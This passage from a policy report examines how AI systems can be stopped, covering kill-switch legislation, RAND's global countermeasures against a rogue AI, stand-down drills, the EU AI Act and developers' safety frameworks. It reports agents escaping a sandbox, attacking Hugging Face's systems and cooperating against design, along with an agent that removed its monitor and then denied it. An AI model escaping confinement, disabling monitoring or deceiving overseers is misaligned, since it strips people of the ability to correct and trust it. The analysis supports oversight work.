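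In all these cases, the company wanted the stop to work and ran the model itself, and no model is known to have resisted. The cases are good evidence about cooperative, centrally hosted systems, but they provide almost no evidence about a system with copies its developer can't control.

### When a working switch costs too much to use

An off switch can work and still go unused because too much depends on the system. Suppose a hospital group suspects that its scheduling agent has a fault that would cause €10 million of harm unless the agent is stopped. If staff can take over the work, a stoppage costs €20,000, and stopping the agent is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 0.2%. If the group has dismissed those staff and a stoppage costs €2 million, the threshold rises to 20%.

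*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this could happen to a whole society. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less need to respond to what people want. Companies and countries that hold back fall behind their competitors, and people who lose influence in one area find it harder to resist in the others. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to restrict them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Each off switch may still work, but the people who could press it would lose out to competitors if they did, or could no longer run essential services without the AI.

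Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, commenting on the paper, doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system follow its designers' intentions. In his view, people could then have their own systems warn them about growing dependence and protect their interests. This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity would drift into powerlessness without noticing, but it is less convincing about the hospital group, whose managers may understand their dependence and still not want to pay for idle staff. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic for a different reason. They expect slow adoption, which would give organisations time to keep alternatives in working order.

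There is little direct evidence on whether dependence on an AI system would make it hard to withdraw. Anthropic's customers managed without Fable 5 for more than two weeks, presumably because they could use other models, which suggests that no single model is yet indispensable. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it restored the old one for paying subscribers within days. A business that had rebuilt its operations around an agent would have stronger reasons to object than users attached to a chatbot. Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise running essential functions without AI, so that withdrawing an agent's authority never becomes impractical.

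### Global measures against a system that has spread

If an AI system had copied itself around the world and threatened human survival, nobody could rely on its provider to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts for such a case. Vermeer chose measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

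The most drastic way to stop a deployed system is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take around 150 explosions. Even that might not work, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may be similarly shielded. The pulses would probably do more damage to the power grids that people would need to respond, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike.

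Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard to do. The network has few central points of failure, and many of the companies that run its backbone are outside the United States. Disabling the servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, might be easier because nine of their 12 operators are American, but it would work slowly and incompletely. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and around 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Any of these methods would also disrupt finance, public safety and the communications of the people fighting the AI. At best they would contain the AI, and somebody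 would still have to remove it from every infected computer.

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools to use up the computing power the rogue system needs or to hunt down its copies. This would be more targeted, but such tools are speculative, and their operators could lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a system that has already spread widely, and that governments should concentrate on preventing such a situation and on planning together in advance. He describes the paper as preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better wherever people can identify the target. His conclusion therefore does not apply to an agent that still runs in a few known places.

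### The kill-switch bills in Congress

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu argues that the June directive forced the federal government to improvise with a trade instrument that allowed only inaction or a worldwide shutdown.

Under the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company is covered if it offers a system to others through a hosted service or similar channel and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have needed computing power worth more than $100 million to develop. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules that require these companies to be able to:

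- stop the system from processing requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down completely.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, lists throttling, or slowing a system down, among the required abilities. But the bill's text obliges the department only to consider requiring gradual measures such as throttling, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

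The homeland security secretary could order a company to act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines very broadly as a system's pursuit of a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

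According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no switch of its own, so the company would have to carry out the order. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

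These powers fit a hosted model that misbehaves for days better than they fit a fast failure, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident and the bill sets no deadline for carrying out an order. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to advance through Hugging Face's systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill would not have covered that attack, since it excludes incidents in structured testing and the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. An order also couldn't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model, or the booking service in the importer's case. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

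The Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, was proposed by John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. Kennedy says it would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and leave the decision to use it with the company. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he tried to fast-track it on 16 September, which needed every senator's consent, and that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. The Senate can still take up the bill in the ordinary way, although the headline of The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* makes the objection sound final. Even before Paul objected, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the AI bills then before Congress to advance.

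Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. The House bill's thresholds partly address this, because a small company that makes prescription software would not be covered. But if the software relied on a covered model, it would stop working when the model was shut down.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes broader criticisms of the House bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion, and more likely to misuse it. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. The bill's own timetable supports his doubt about speed. The risk of misuse is harder to judge.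 The bill requires orders to be proportionate and reported to Congress, but an appeal would usually succeed only after the shutdown had done its damage. Reason also relays concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to a single incident. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the incident can't have been the original reason for the bill.

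### Stand-down drills

A shutdown switch required by law may still not work. Homeland Security Newswire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost access to every system and stopped all activity. The organisation should test agents as a team, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work separately but cooperated. Agents should have no access to the organisation's systems until they pass. Read literally, this rule would make the drill impossible, because an agent can't lose access it doesn't have, so the first drills need a realistic copy of the systems.

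In a good drill for the importer, staff would start the agent, let it delegate work for several hours, and order it to stop halfway through a task. They would then watch the carrier's own records for new bookings instead of relying on the agent's report or the operator's screen. Eurasia Review adds that organisations should measure how long it takes to revoke authority across everything the agent has set up, and report the slowest results as well as the average. It also says missing records should count against the agent. If nobody can tell whether the stop worked, the operator should reduce the agent's permissions until somebody can.

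Organisations would have to run many drills to establish a low failure rate. If an agent stops properly in all 30 of 30 independent drills, its true failure rate could still be almost 10% (at the 95% confidence level). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure. A new model, tool or way of delegating work also makes earlier results less relevant. An agent might recognise a drill and behave better than usual, but this matters less when the drill tests whether keys expire and other services stop, since neither depends on the agent's cooperation.

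## What do current laws assume about control, and where are the gaps?

The US Congress is still debating kill switches, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require certain AI systems to have a stop button, though not before December 2027. The Act also requires companies to monitor these systems, suspend them when there is a problem and report accidents. Most of these measures work only if someone notices the problem, understands it and can still access the system.

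### What the EU AI Act requires

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act doesn't define "agent". The Act treats an agent as an AI system and regulates the model inside it under separate rules. The company that trained the model and the company that sells the agent often have different duties.

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for systems apply to those it calls high-risk. Some are regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment, or safety components of such products. Others have a use listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Whether a system counts as high-risk therefore depends largely on its intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.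 Providers must also consider misuse they can reasonably foresee.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | What the duty assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | Design it so that people can oversee and stop it | Somebody can tell when to stop it, and stopping is safe |
| 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules | The provider can reach every copy |
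| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Monitor it, and suspend it if it may be dangerous | The deployer notices the danger |
| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Tests reveal the important risks |
| 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Collect and analyse data on its performance in use | Customers' data reach the provider |
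| 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Report serious incidents | Somebody links the harm to the system |

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to detect anomalies, override its output and stop it "in a safe state". An agent halfway through a task may have no such state. The article also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may do little to help someone who must approve hundreds of actions.

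Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every step. Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Nannini and colleagues conclude that if an action is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk, a person must be able to intervene before it happens, not just review it afterwards. They suggest that software suspend only the steps that depend on the disputed action, so the rest of the task can continue. An AI travel agent waiting for permission to buy a ticket could still compare hotels but couldn't book a taxi to the airport.

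They also argue that an instruction such as "do not delete files" doesn't count as a security control, because a model may not follow it. Instead, the software around the model should give it no way to delete files. This is sound engineering, but it is their interpretation of the Act, and several of the technical standards that would settle the matter were still confidential drafts when they wrote.

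Deployers must do more than monitor a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think a system poses a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. However, the duty to suspend applies only once the deployer has reason for concern, so it does little about a failure nobody has noticed.

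### What applies now and what the Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance was more burdensome than expected because the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The stop-button requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend therefore don't apply yet. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce them since August 2026. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's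 *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

The Omnibus didn't expressly postpone Articles 72 and 73, judging by the text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But they concern only high-risk systems, so they have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply. The Omnibus also made Article 72 less strict. Providers must still have a monitoring plan, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for it and will issue guidance by September 2027 instead.

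Another provision extends the delay for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. These systems generally come under the rules only after a significant change in their design. An agent sold in early 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, even if its behaviour changed as it accumulated memories and new tasks.

The Omnibus also gives the provider's own description more weight. An AI system now counts as a safety component only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for automation, convenience or efficiency don't qualify, which spares makers of harmless software a lot of paperwork. But an agent meant to save time in a factory could still cause an accident there.

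### How the Code of Practice treats loss of control

The EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models deal more directly with loss of control than any of its other rules already in force. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models as posing such risk. Nannini and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office thinks a model's autonomy and access to tools could decide whether it is designated.

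The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess, including loss of control. It lists possible sources of that risk, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having one's goals changed. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and may continue to develop, release or use a model only if the risk stays within that limit. Otherwise they must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. Under the Code, independent outsiders should also evaluate most models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

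Signatories have to ask whether people could still direct, modify or shut down the model, which is closer to a test of controllability than anything in the rules for high-risk systems. But each company sets its own limit. The assessment also concerns the model, while much of the danger depends on the permissions a customer later gives an agent. A developer may find in tests that a model rarely exceeds its instructions, and not know that a customer has connected it to a payroll system.

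Signatories must also report serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. If that deadline had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had until 25 July, five days after it discovered its part in the attack. The agents had stopped long before then, so the report could not have limited the attack, though it could have helped other companies look for similar intrusions.

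### A scheduling agent that starts to make payments

Suppose a furniture maker in the EU buys an AI agent to schedule meetings. The vendor built the agent on another company's general-purpose model. Over several months, the furniture maker's staff connect the agent to the business's bank account and to the code of its online shop. The agent starts to pay invoices and edit the code.

The model's developer is the model's provider, the vendor is the agent's provider, and the furniture maker is the deployer. The agent's intended purpose is still scheduling, because the vendor described it that way. Payments and programming are outside that purpose, but going outside it triggers few duties under the Act by itself, since neither activity is on the high-risk list. The table adds a fourth task for comparison and assumes the high-risk rules already apply.

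| What the agent does | High-risk? | Who must oversee it (Articles 14 and 26) | Who must report a serious incident (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranges meetings | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Pays invoices | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Edits the online shop's code | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Chooses which job applicants to interview | Yes | The provider supplies the means, and the furniture maker assigns trained staff | The provider |

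The last row follows from Nannini and colleagues' reading of Annex III, under which an agent that schedules interviews according to applicants' attributes is high-risk, whatever its vendor calls it. The Act is right to protect job applicants, but its categories depend much more on whom a system may harm than on how hard it would be to stop. An agent with access to a bank account and live software can do irreversible damage within minutes, yet the Act's duties to oversee it and report its failures don't apply.

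Other laws may still cover the agent. Data protection law applies if it handles personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, may apply if its code ends up in products for sale. If the model poses systemic risk, its developer must also report serious incidents involving it. But the developer may never learn about mistakes such as a furniture maker's agent paying the wrong supplier.

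If the furniture maker starts using the agent to select applicants, it changes the agent's intended purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25. It then has to produce technical documentation and have the system's conformity assessed, although it knows very little about how the agent works. The vendor would normally have to help, but not if it had clearly stated that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. Without that help, the furniture maker may have duties it cannot fulfill.

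The law is less clear when nobody decides to change the system's purpose. Suppose the agent has access to applicants' CVs and starts ranking them on its own because this fills the calendar more efficiently. Article 25 was written for people who change a system's purpose, but here the agent made the change. Nannini and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call runtime behavioural drift. An agent may adapt gradually, which makes it hard to tell when the changes amount to a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace such drift.

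They advise starting with a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. In the furniture maker's case, such a list would have shown that the scheduling agent needed access only to calendars. If the vendor had built in that limit, the payments could not have happened, but the Act's high-risk rules do not require this for an ordinary scheduling agent.

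### When knowledge and control are in different hands

Lawyers at Queen Mary University of London think the furniture maker's difficulty is typical. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, compared the AI Act with data protection law and with UK rules for online platforms and financial services. They found that all four assume a regulated company can foresee the risks of its activities, control them and explain what went wrong. The rules also assume that people make the decisions, which other people can then judge.

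Agents weaken these assumptions because the company sets a goal and the agent chooses the means. The supply chain weakens them further because knowledge is split among firms. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it. The integrator that adapts the model knows the banking sector but may not know what the developer found in its tests. The bank knows its own plans but may not know the model's weaknesses or how the integrator adapted it. The firms may also make choices that are reasonable separately but dangerous in combination. For example, a developer could train a model to persist when a step fails, an integrator could let it retry payments, and a bank could raise its spending limit.

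Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event is much less effective for AI agents. Regulators normally study a failure to prevent the next one, but an agent's decisions are hard to reproduce, and its explanation of them may be false. Regulators therefore learn little from a single breach about whether the same agent, or a similar one, would repeat it. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic about some failures. OpenAI's investigators reconstructed many of the Hugging Face agents' steps to the minute. Investigators can also find out which permission made a harmful action possible, even if they can't explain why the model took it.

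Contracts can pass some of the missing knowledge along the supply chain. When firms outsource important functions, the UK's financial regulator already requires them to secure cooperation and access to data from their suppliers, and Reed and colleagues say this has led suppliers to offer suitable terms. But AI companies will probably resist making promises about system behaviour they can't predict. The UK's regime for critical third parties applies to suppliers more directly. The Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and those suppliers must assess themselves every year, test emergency scenarios and take part in incident exercises.

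Regulating suppliers would put more of the burden on companies like Microsoft, which funded the research. The main difficulty is that each country and sector might impose different rules on the same few developers. Reed and colleagues also doubt that regulators have the expertise to combine everything they would learn, and want agents to be supervised while they are running, almost certainly by AI systems. This could help regulators see problems sooner, but they would have to establish that their monitors don't miss the same failures as the companies' monitors.

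### Outcome duties and process duties

When a law requires a result, what a company knew or controlled can seem irrelevant, because the company either achieved the result or didn't. Data protection law works largely in this way. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must comply with the law's principles and be able to prove it. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing to use an agent is itself a decision about why and how to process data, so the organisation can't blame the agent.

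Regulators have already rejected the excuse that no person chose the harm an AI system caused. A scoring system at the Dutch tax authority flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate and that it had merely understood the model poorly. The data protection authority replied that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. Data protection authorities in several countries took a similar view of Clearview AI, whose software automatically collected more than three billion face images.

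These cases strongly suggest that "the AI did it" is not a general defence. But the systems involved did roughly what their operators had set them up to do, even if the operators misunderstood the results, so the cases don't show how a regulator would treat a company whose agent had broken out of well-designed restrictions.

The AI Act relies more on processes. It requires companies to keep records, test systems and train staff, and an inspector can check whether they have done so. Reed and colleagues warn that this can turn compliance into box-ticking, which improves safety only if lawmakers chose the right requirements. A fixed list can burden companies with steps that don't suit their systems and still miss risks that nobody foresaw when the law was written.

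| | Outcome duties | Process duties |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the regulator | Did the prohibited harm occur? | Did the company take the required steps? |
| Effect of an agent's unpredictability | No excuse in principle | The company may have complied and still caused harm |
| Main strength | Leaves the company free to choose its precautions | Can require precautions before any harm |
| Main weakness | Usually acts after the harm | Depends on lawmakers choosing useful steps |

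The difference is smaller in practice. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators publish guidance on how to achieve an outcome and are then lenient with companies that follow it. No set of precautions removes every risk, so regulators also find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. The resulting standard is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty.

Outcome duties can still encourage caution when a company can't predict what an agent will do. A company that knows it can't predict how an agent would use its bank account can refuse to connect the account. It has a good reason to refuse if it must pay for the harm even if it couldn't have predicted it. This incentive is weaker when the potential harm exceeds what the company could pay.

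For duties that call for reasonable care, Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an agent to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Courts could apply this standard immediately, because they already know how to judge professionals. Reed and colleagues compare the remaining risk to that of an employee who goes rogue. The comparison is weaker for agents that share a model, because many of them could go rogue at the same time for the same reason.

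### How monitoring can increase a company's liability

Reed and colleagues also argue that regulation can discourage companies from looking for failures. A company that monitors closely produces evidence against itself and may have to act on it, whereas one that monitors little can plausibly say that it didn't know. The evidence can count under several laws at once. If a bank's monitoring finds that its agent discriminates, for example, the bank may have breached financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act.

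Monitoring an agent and reporting its breaches lowers a company's expected fines only if the reduced fine for a reported breach is less than the full fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator discovers the breach itself. Suppose an agent commits 20 breaches a year, the regulator discovers 10% of them by itself, and the full fine is €50,000 per breach. A company that doesn't look for breaches expects to pay €100,000. If it monitors the agent, finds 16 breaches and reports them at a reduced fine of €10,000 each, it pays €160,000, plus an expected €20,000 for the four it missed. The reduced fine would have to be below €5,000 for monitoring to save money, and lower still once the cost of monitoring is included.

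The calculation leaves out the main benefit of monitoring, which is that a company can stop a fault before it causes more breaches. If the company corrected the agent after the first two breaches and reported both, it would pay €20,000 instead of €100,000. Monitoring is also worthwhile when someone else would notice the harm anyway, as a supplier would notice a missing payment. The incentive not to monitor is strongest for hidden harms that continue after the company has found them, either because it can't fix the agent or because the agent is too profitable to switch off.

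Reed and colleagues offer no data on how many companies avoid monitoring for this reason. Their own sources include a possible remedy, since the UK's data protection regulator says it takes self-reporting into account when deciding how to respond. Lawmakers can also require monitoring, as Article 26 does, so that failing to monitor is itself a breach. A company could still monitor badly on purpose, so regulators would have to judge the quality of the monitoring, not just whether it exists.

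### Incident reports and the laws of California and New York

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only after serious harm has occurred. Its definition of a serious incident, which the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidance, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that disables its monitoring and does nothing else has not caused a serious incident under this definition.

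The provider must report harm as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the harm, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. The final deadline is counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the first report may be incomplete and that the provider must then investigate promptly.

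US states have concentrated on the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earn over $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act applies to similar companies from 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents |
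| EU Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |

SB 53 mentions loss of control, but counts it as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack would not have met that condition. A separate category, which doesn't require injury, is more useful for oversight. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that removed a monitor in October and then denied it comes close to this description, although it is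 debatable whether such a minor case shows a higher risk of catastrophe.

California's SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of models more fully than the AI Act does. Large developers must explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, although Article 55 mentions risks that arise while a model is being developed. Unlike the EU Code, SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation, and developers only have to disclose how far they use outside assessors.

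All these rules direct the report to a public authority. None requires a developer whose agent has entered someone's computer to warn the owner, though other laws, such as data breach laws, sometimes do. In the Medicare case, a report to regulators in Brussels or California would not by itself have alerted the portal's owner.

### Which gaps a clearer rule could close

Lawmakers could close much of the gap in scope without new technology. They could require controls for any agent that can move money, change live software or delegate work to other programs, whatever its stated purpose. The Omnibus already contains a model for this. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems meant for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A similar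 rule could cover agents that foreseeably exceed their permissions. It would work less well for rare failures, which may be foreseeable in general but impossible to reproduce on demand. Lawmakers could also end the exemption for testing once an agent under test can reach other people's systems.

Better drafting would close only part of the gap in **timing**. A rule could require companies to report near misses and to warn affected owners within hours. But even a two-day deadline is too long for an intrusion as fast as the one at Hugging Face. Shorter deadlines don't help with failures that companies detect weeks later, and better detection depends on technical progress. For actions that quickly become irreversible, the law would have to require limits set in advance.

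Knowledge can be missing for two reasons, which need different remedies. Sometimes one company has it but keeps it internal, and a law can require developers to share test results, known weaknesses and the assumptions behind their safeguards. In other cases nobody has the knowledge yet. OpenAI, for example, has full access to the agents that weakened its monitoring but still hasn't established why they did it. A law can't make companies explain behaviour that no researcher can explain, but it can make them wait until they have an explanation.

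A law can also give somebody the **authority** to stop an agent, as Article 26 does within the deployer's organisation. The Act does less for outsiders. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems but had no right under the Act to make OpenAI stop them. Lawmakers could require developers to staff an emergency contact at all hours and to act on credible requests. Anyone given authority over an agent must also have the practical means to stop it. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures nobody in that position could have prevented. Once an open-weight model has spread to private computers, no rule can give the developer the technical means to stop it.

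The gap in **remedy** is widest for people and companies that had nothing to do with the agent. Under the AI Act, they can complain to an authority, and people affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation, but fines don't go to the victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defects even if they weren't negligent. But only individuals can claim, and not for property they use solely for work. The furniture maker would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, and a stranger whose business the agent had disrupted would usually have to prove that somebody was at fault. Strict liability with compulsory insurance could cover both for losses such as a missed order or a ruined database, but compensation can't undo the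 disclosure of a medical file.

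## What do developers' frameworks require before deployment, and what more has been proposed?

Much of the law on advanced AI, including the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, relies on frameworks, which are rules that developers write for themselves. Twelve companies published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that lawmakers increasingly use them to hold companies to account.

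The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds. Each company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and strengthens its safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. This helps with controllability only if the rules also cover internal use, the company must show it can still correct the model, and it must stop when its safeguards aren't ready.

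### How thresholds trigger safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. An internal group advises on these decisions, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't increase.

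On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already paused many research workloads in August until they could meet a stricter security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the threshold changed what the company did before release. But the framework had not ensured adequate monitoring in July. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that broke out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

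Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns systems that could automate AI research. The fourth covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that this sabotage won't happen, for example by showing that the systems couldn't commit it unnoticed. This recommendation for the whole industry comes close to a test of whether people can still correct a system, but Anthropic's own commitment is to describe its models, its monitoring and the remaining risk in public Risk Reports every three to six months.

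The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe. For advanced AI research capabilities, this review also covers large-scale internal use. The framework also covers models that might undermine human control, and proposes automated monitoring of their written reasoning. It leaves open what DeepMind would do once that reasoning is no longer informative, a problem OpenAI has begun to see with Astra.

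| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that people can still correct the system | No separate requirement | An argument against irreversible sabotage, recommended but not promised | Monitoring for models that might undermine human control |
| Internal use | Safeguards during development at Critical | Risk Reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks | Safety case before large-scale internal use at some levels |
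| Duty to stop | No release without safeguards, but leaders make the final decision | Only in certain competitive situations | No release until the company accepts its own safety case |

These thresholds mostly measure what a model can do. They say little about its access or how quickly people could respond to a failure.

OpenAI has since measured its response more directly. In November, it described a central "Control Room" that can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, without relying on each project's own shutdown mechanism. OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring in place. In the replay, the monitoring alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models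 attempt unexpected actions during training*. A framework could require figures like these before release. However, the 35 seconds exclude the time people need to decide whether to give the instruction, and the replay tested the monitoring on an attack that OpenAI had already studied.

Internal use remains less tightly regulated than release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Anthropic has a review before internal deployment. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This publication rule does not stop it from using the model in the meantime.

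### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's earlier, simpler rule, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic (2026) replaced this rule with version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It accepts that this has not yet happened.

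The current version still contains commitments to delay, but they depend on competitors. The last row below follows from the others and is not in the policy.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
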